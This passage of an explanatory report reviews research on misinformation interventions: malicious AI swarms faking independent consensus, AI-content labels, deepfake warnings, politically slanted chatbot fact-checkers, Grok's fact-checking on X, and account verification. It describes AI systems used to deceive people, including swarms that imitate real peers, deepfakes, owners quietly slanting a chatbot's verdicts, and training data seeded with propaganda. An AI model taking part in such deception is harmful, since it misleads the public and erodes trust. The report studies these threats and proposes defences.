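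In the UTS article, Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation, gives several good reasons to doubt how far the exposure experiment applies today. The experiment removed only sources that fact-checkers had already flagged, and misleading content that nobody flags can matter more. One estimate for COVID-19 vaccines put the total impact of unflagged content at 46 times that of flagged misinformation. The experiment's three months are also short compared with the years over which people form political attitudes.

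The comparison group also had an unusual feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that Facebook's emergency measures after the 2020 election reduced misinformation for everyone, by about 24% according to the estimate Rizoiu cites. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of reducing misinformation further. Meta paid part of the costs and employed some of the authors, although the lead academics had the final say over the text.

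A more basic limitation is that the experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people but not what they heard from friends, television and politicians, so a participant who no longer saw a rumour on Facebook could still hear it elsewhere. If a platform removed the rumour for everyone, fewer friends would repeat it, and the effect on each person could be larger. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that their results give little guidance on what happens when a platform stops penalising such sources, as Meta has done in the United States. Exposure there could now rise well above its 2020 level, and a trial that reduced a small amount of misinformation cannot show the effect of a large increase.

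## Interventions against AI-generated falsehoods, and AI as fact-checker

Generative AI could cause the large increase in false content that the Facebook and Instagram experiment could not test. It can also fabricate a video of a politician confessing to a crime, or invent hundreds of users who all seem to believe a fringe claim. But it can check claims too, and many people on X already use it for that.

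### More output and invented peers

AI has already increased the output of propaganda. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it began using AI, and a survey experiment that detected no loss of credibility. Small AI models that run on ordinary computers can also write political posts in the voice of an invented person, although nobody has yet tested them in a real campaign.

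A campaign that produces more content does not necessarily have more influence. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) argues that relying on human labour limited such campaigns and that AI could remove this limit.

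The article describes a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older bots mostly repeated the same message, which made them easier to detect. A swarm could spread one claim through several communities, writing in each one's style and liking its own posts, so that many people would seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

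Bayes' rule shows why independence matters. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true, then sees ten strangers endorse it, each of whom is 1.5 times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. If the strangers are independent, their endorsements multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total, and the reader should now think the claim 86% likely. If one person controls all ten accounts, the endorsements count as at most one, which would raise the probability only to 14%. If that person would promote the claim whether or not it was true, the probability should stay at 10%.

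The *Science* article also states that people update their opinions "based on peer norms, more so than evidence". The debunking dialogues suggest the opposite for beliefs. The claim is better supported for sharing. A count of "misleading" tags reduced sharing more when the tags came from the reader's own party, and an AI swarm could fake such a count.

Much of the danger is still a forecast:

| Development | Evidence |
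|---|---|
| A state-backed campaign using AI to write articles | Observed |
| Deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Observed |
| Networks of websites that seem designed to feed false stories to AI models | Observed, though their purpose is inferred |
| Autonomous swarms running influence campaigns at scale | No clear evidence as of October 2026 |
| Swarms changing election results or destroying trust in institutions | Forecast |

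Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect people and AI to run campaigns together before fully autonomous swarms appear. Local people would supply real accounts, cultural knowledge and credibility, while the AI would translate, vary the wording and test which version works. These campaigns would be harder to detect than a network of bots because many of the accounts would belong to real people.

### What an "AI-generated" label does

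One defence is to label AI-generated content. A process label describes how an image was made, while a harm label warns that it may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one real social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. After a distracting task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

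| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1 | −0.14 |
| Manipulated | 1 | −0.27 |
| False | 1 | −0.23 |
| Digitally altered, could mislead | 2 | −0.28 |
| AI-generated, could mislead | 2 | −0.34 |

All the labels reduced belief, but the plain "AI-generated" label had a small effect. If answers follow a bell curve, about 56% of people who saw no label believed the claims more than the average person who saw this one. The label also did little to reduce people's stated willingness to share or like the post. These experiments used only misleading posts, so they did not measure how labels affect true ones.

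*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels on AI-generated images made people doubt that the images were authentic, as intended. But the labels also reduced people's belief in the accompanying posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. An AI-generated picture of a flooded street can illustrate an accurate report of a flood, so a label on the picture doesn't show that the report is false.

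Labelling AI-generated images can also affect how people judge posts without labels. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), 1,354 people judged true and false claims paired with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels raised the share of false claims with AI images that people recognised as false from 82.1% to 84.9%. But labels also made people worse at recognising true claims with AI images and false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, people became very slightly worse at telling true from false. Some may have taken a missing label as a sign that the claim was true. That would be a serious problem, because so much misinformation pairs real photographs with false captions.

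Results from other experiments differ in the details. In *It Works When It Works*, labels convinced people that AI had helped to make political images, whether or not it had, but changed neither how true the images seemed nor people's willingness to engage with them. In a Chinese experiment, 433 people rated eight posts about food safety and disease, all of which GPT-4 had rewritten (ScienceBlog, *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*). The label lowered the credibility of true posts and raised that of false ones, according to the press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026). Because the experiment used only eight posts, that pattern could depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

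Labeling a written argument as AI-generated may not change how persuasive it is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 points, and it made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*. Most participants believed the label. It is reasonable that the label made no difference, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, unlike a photograph, which is evidence only if a camera took it.

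Graded information about where content comes from (its provenance) may work better than a yes-or-no label. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), people who saw no indicator could not tell true statements from false ones that an AI had made up. Graded indicators restored this ability better than a simple AI label, which participants seemed to treat as a sign of risk. But taking a screenshot removes the provenance data attached to an image, which surprised some participants in a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

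Labels also give people a reason not to disclose their use of AI if labelled posts get less attention. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms apply European labelling rules, cites evidence that engagement can fall when content carries an AI label. People who want to deceive have the strongest reason not to disclose, so a system that relies on disclosure will tend to label harmless content and miss the most harmful.

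### Deepfakes after a warning

A deepfake is a realistic recording, generated or altered by AI, of someone doing or saying something they never did. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard a deepfake after learning that it is fake. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. Some first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others received only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or no warning. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

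The table shows the percentage in the second experiment who thought Carter was guilty and gave the video as a reason:

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Confession inaudible | 10.4% | – | – |

On a scale from −3 to 3, average belief in Carter's guilt was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 after the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 after the deepfake with a specific warning. The warning removed about 63% of the video's effect. In the other two experiments, 53% and 56% of people given a specific warning still relied on the deepfake. The third experiment used a different story, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

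Disbelief in the warning cannot fully explain this. Among people in the first experiment who accepted that the video was fake, 54% still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. One possible reason is that participants knew Carter did not exist, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. They also had almost no other evidence, although they could answer "impossible to say".

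Warnings can also make people doubt real videos. The general warning lowered people's belief in Carter's guilt whether the recording was real or a deepfake, even though it did not make them think the deepfake was fake. When people were falsely told that the real recording was a deepfake, many believed it. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by claiming that the video is a deepfake, a benefit that researchers call the liar's dividend.

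Warnings will probably matter more as deepfakes improve, because the videos will have fewer defects to notice. In all three experiments, people who thought the deepfake was fake cited something about the video, such as visual defects, more often than they cited the warning.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but belief remained higher than among people who had never seen the video.

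In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Compared with the respected doctor and no warning, the warning and the bad reputation together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The warning helped more when the witness seemed respectable, perhaps because the bad introduction had already made viewers doubt her.

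The explanation is probably the same as in the warehouse fire experiment. Viewers who discount the witness have no other driver to blame, so they keep blaming the politician. The arson evidence in the fire experiment suggests that a warning that also named the real driver might work better, but Spearing and colleagues did not test one. When investigators know what really happened, a label should identify the fake and link to the true account.

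Deepfakes can also harm someone's reputation without convincing anyone of a specific claim. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) describes a study in which manipulated videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks did not undo all the damage. This resembles the belief echoes Thorson found with written accusations.

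### Chatbots with a political slant

An AI fact-checker can answer anyone in seconds, but its owner can give it a political slant. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot and tested them on 705 Americans. Both used GPT-5.1, searched the web, and had to cite established fact-checking sites where possible. But each could search only news sites on its own side and was instructed to express that side's principles.

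Participants first rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. In the first study they used both chatbots in turn, and in the second they chose one. The table shows the average change in trust:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
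| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People's trust in false headlines fell by about as much whether they thought the chatbot's politics were close to their own or far from them. The first study found one exception for true headlines. When a headline favoured the other side, people's trust in it rose less if the chatbot also seemed to belong to that side. The trust view would predict a much larger reduction in influence for a fact-checker that searches only the other side's media.

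He et al. showed participants which news outlets each chatbot used but did not tell them that the chatbot was biased. Politics might matter more if party leaders attacked a particular chatbot, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that explicit warnings about bias weakened an AI's effect.

People also followed wrong verdicts. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Part of this effect may come from participants giving the answer they thought was expected, which can't be ruled out because the study had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot. But the pattern agrees with the experiments in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories.

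### Asking Grok

Anyone on X can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether the post is true. Perplexity, an AI search company, has offered a similar account on X. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Renault, Mosleh and others counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to the two between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats.

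Renault and colleagues also had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 of the posts. An older version, Grok-3, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 therefore differed from the professionals on these posts about as much as they differed among themselves, so the 57.9% is not a measure of how often it was right.

Wack and Warren collected a 10% random sample of requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies a total of about 480,000 over the two months. They also compared Grok's answers with Community Notes on 29,294 of the posts people had asked about.

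| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30,390 answers recovered | 3.3% of posts had a public note |
| Typical speed | 59 seconds after the request | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, where a note appeared |
| Can publicly confirm a true post | Yes | No |

Grok called 51.4% of the posts true when it gave a clear verdict. If its verdicts are roughly right, people who doubt a post may be as likely to doubt something true as something false. Community Notes cannot help with doubts about true posts, because X's rules prevent notes that confirm a post from appearing. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on posts in the sample. Grok can reassure people as well as correct them, so it might reduce the excessive suspicion that some warnings cause.

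Grok's advantage in coverage is smaller than it looks. A public note appears under the post for everyone who sees it, while Grok replies to the person who asked. Wack and Warren cite research by Bobek and others, which found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences. People who believe a false claim also have little reason to ask Grok about it.

One compromise is for AI to write Community Notes and for people to keep rating them. The timing data suggest that this would improve coverage more than speed. Among posts that received a note, contributors typically wrote it half an hour after the first request to Grok, so most of the 7.3-hour delay probably comes from waiting for ratings. But 84% of the posts received no note, and an AI could draft notes for many of them. Raters would have many more notes to judge, and the delay could grow unless more people rated them.

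### Trust in an AI that can be wrong

People seem to trust AI and human fact-checkers about equally overall. In an experiment led by Penn State researchers, 291 Americans saw simulated posts that an AI or human fact-checkers had supposedly checked. McVerry (2026), in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, reports that participants expected AI to be objective and accurate but also to lack human judgement, and that these views cancelled out in their effect on trust. Participants trusted AI more to spot suspicious wording and people more to piece together evidence from several sources. They also preferred verdicts that came with an explanation.

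The second expectation may already be out of date, since current AI models can search and compare many sources quickly. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks AI can do this much more efficiently than people. If so, some users will distrust AI for tasks it does well and trust it to judge a text by its style, which is weak evidence of whether a claim is true.

Who corrects a chatbot's mistake also affects how much people trust the chatbot. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, an "expert" chatbot or a web page corrected the statement. All three reduced belief in it about equally, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after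 the expert chatbot's correction and 4.76 after the web page's.

People who felt more connected to Drew changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew made the correction. A social tie to the messenger may therefore strengthen a correction. The evidence is weak, because each group had only 40 people and the researchers did not randomly vary how connected people felt. On average, the web page corrected beliefs as well as Drew did.

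Sen and Lee recommend that chatbots correct their own mistakes. That makes sense for spreading the correction, but higher trust after a mistake is not always good, because someone who has just learned that a chatbot gives wrong health advice has reason to trust it less. The study also lacked a comparison group whose chatbot made no mistake, so it is unclear whether self-correction fully preserved trust or only limited the loss.

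### Designing an AI fact-checker

**Accuracy.** He and colleagues' first study allows a rough estimate of how accurate a fact-checker needs to be. For one true and one false headline, two correct verdicts widened the gap in trust by 0.93 + 0.78 = 1.71 points. Two wrong verdicts narrowed it by 0.96 + 0.45 = 1.41. If the share of correct verdicts is a, the average change in the gap is:

1.71a − 1.41(1 − a)

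The gap widens by 1.40 points at 90% accuracy and by 0.46 at 60%. Below about 45%, the chatbot makes people worse at telling true from false. The real threshold could differ, because the chatbots made their mistakes on particular headlines rather than at random. Exceeding the threshold is also a low standard for a system that serves so many people. At 90% accuracy, a system that answered 480,000 requests in two months would give 48,000 wrong verdicts.

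The instructions given to an AI matter too. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, telling the AI to be accurate barely weakened its ability to debunk them. Developers should also test how people respond to the verdict "unverifiable". In He and colleagues' first study, it reduced trust in true headlines by 0.63 points and in false ones by 0.49, so people did not treat it as neutral.

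When participants could choose their AI fact-checker, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Both chatbots still moved trust in the right direction when they were correct, which suggests that platforms can let people choose without losing most of the benefit. But the left-leaning chatbot correctly identified 88% to 91% of true headlines, compared with 80% to 86% for the right-leaning one. A platform that offers a choice should therefore hold every option to the same standard of accuracy and publish the results.

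The same study shows why the platform's owner should not make the choice alone. The researchers changed each chatbot's slant with a written instruction and a list of permitted websites. An owner could do the same without telling users. Because people also follow wrong verdicts, users might not notice that the answers had become less reliable.

**Catching errors.** Users can check an answer only if they can see its evidence. Only 30% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Requiring links would be a simple improvement. The Penn State participants preferred explanations, which suggests that users would welcome links too.

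A second AI can flag some of the first one's mistakes. Among the verdicts it could resolve, Perplexity's model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. A platform could send the disagreements to human reviewers. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because two models that learned from the same web pages can make the same mistake. Websites that seem designed to feed false stories to AI could mislead both models in this way. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. It also showed that further training on such material made models more favourable to Chinese institutions and leaders.

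When someone finds a mistake in a chatbot's answer, the chatbot should correct it where the answer first appeared. Sen and Lee's results suggest that this will reduce the false belief as much as a correction from an outside source would. The platform should also publish how often the chatbot makes mistakes, so that users don't trust it more than it deserves.

People seem to be needed more to investigate claims than to deliver the results. The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues were accurate partly because they drew on sites where human fact-checkers had already investigated the claims. If platforms stop paying for that work, AI fact-checkers will have less to draw on, especially for new or local claims. For some people, AI may even be better than humans at delivering the results. He and colleagues cite research by Horne in which AI warning labels worked better than labels from other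 sources among people who distrusted news organisations.

Human messengers, such as local journalists and health workers, are still necessary where AI cannot reach people or works poorly in their language. In 2025, only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet, and radio was the most common source of news in 38 countries surveyed there. A rumour that starts online can reach a village by radio or word of mouth without the online correction reaching it too. AI models also perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes convincing falsehoods harder to write in those languages but also harder for software to detect. The deep-canvassing experiments also support sending a person when the aim is to change how people feel about a group.

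### Showing that peers are real

Fact-checking a single claim does not correct a false impression of how many people believe it. To correct that impression, readers need to know whether the accounts they see belong to real, independent people. The *Science* article by Schroeder and colleagues proposes that platforms continuously look for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too closely coordinated to be accidental, and that outsiders audit the results. It also proposes stronger proof that a human is behind an account. The article reports no test of whether these measures would work.

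Each of these measures has drawbacks. Real protesters also post the same slogan at the same moment, so a detector could silence a genuine movement. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and dissidents may need anonymity to stay safe. The article therefore suggests letting verified people post under pseudonyms, verifying them again periodically to catch stolen accounts, and charging a token fee that would add up for someone with thousands of accounts.

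Verifying that an account belongs to a human does not show that the opinions it posts are that person's own. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed campaigns in which real people post messages that an AI wrote for them. These accounts would pass any test for being human, so a platform would also have to look for coordination. Community Notes faces a similar problem, because an operator could create raters on both sides, have them disagree for months, and then have them agree on one note.

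Platforms could start by counting only verified accounts in their public totals of likes, reposts and tags, while still letting anonymous accounts post. People respond to these totals, so others have a reason to fake them. This change would make it harder for a few operators to pass as a crowd, though it would not stop a swarm from arguing with people.
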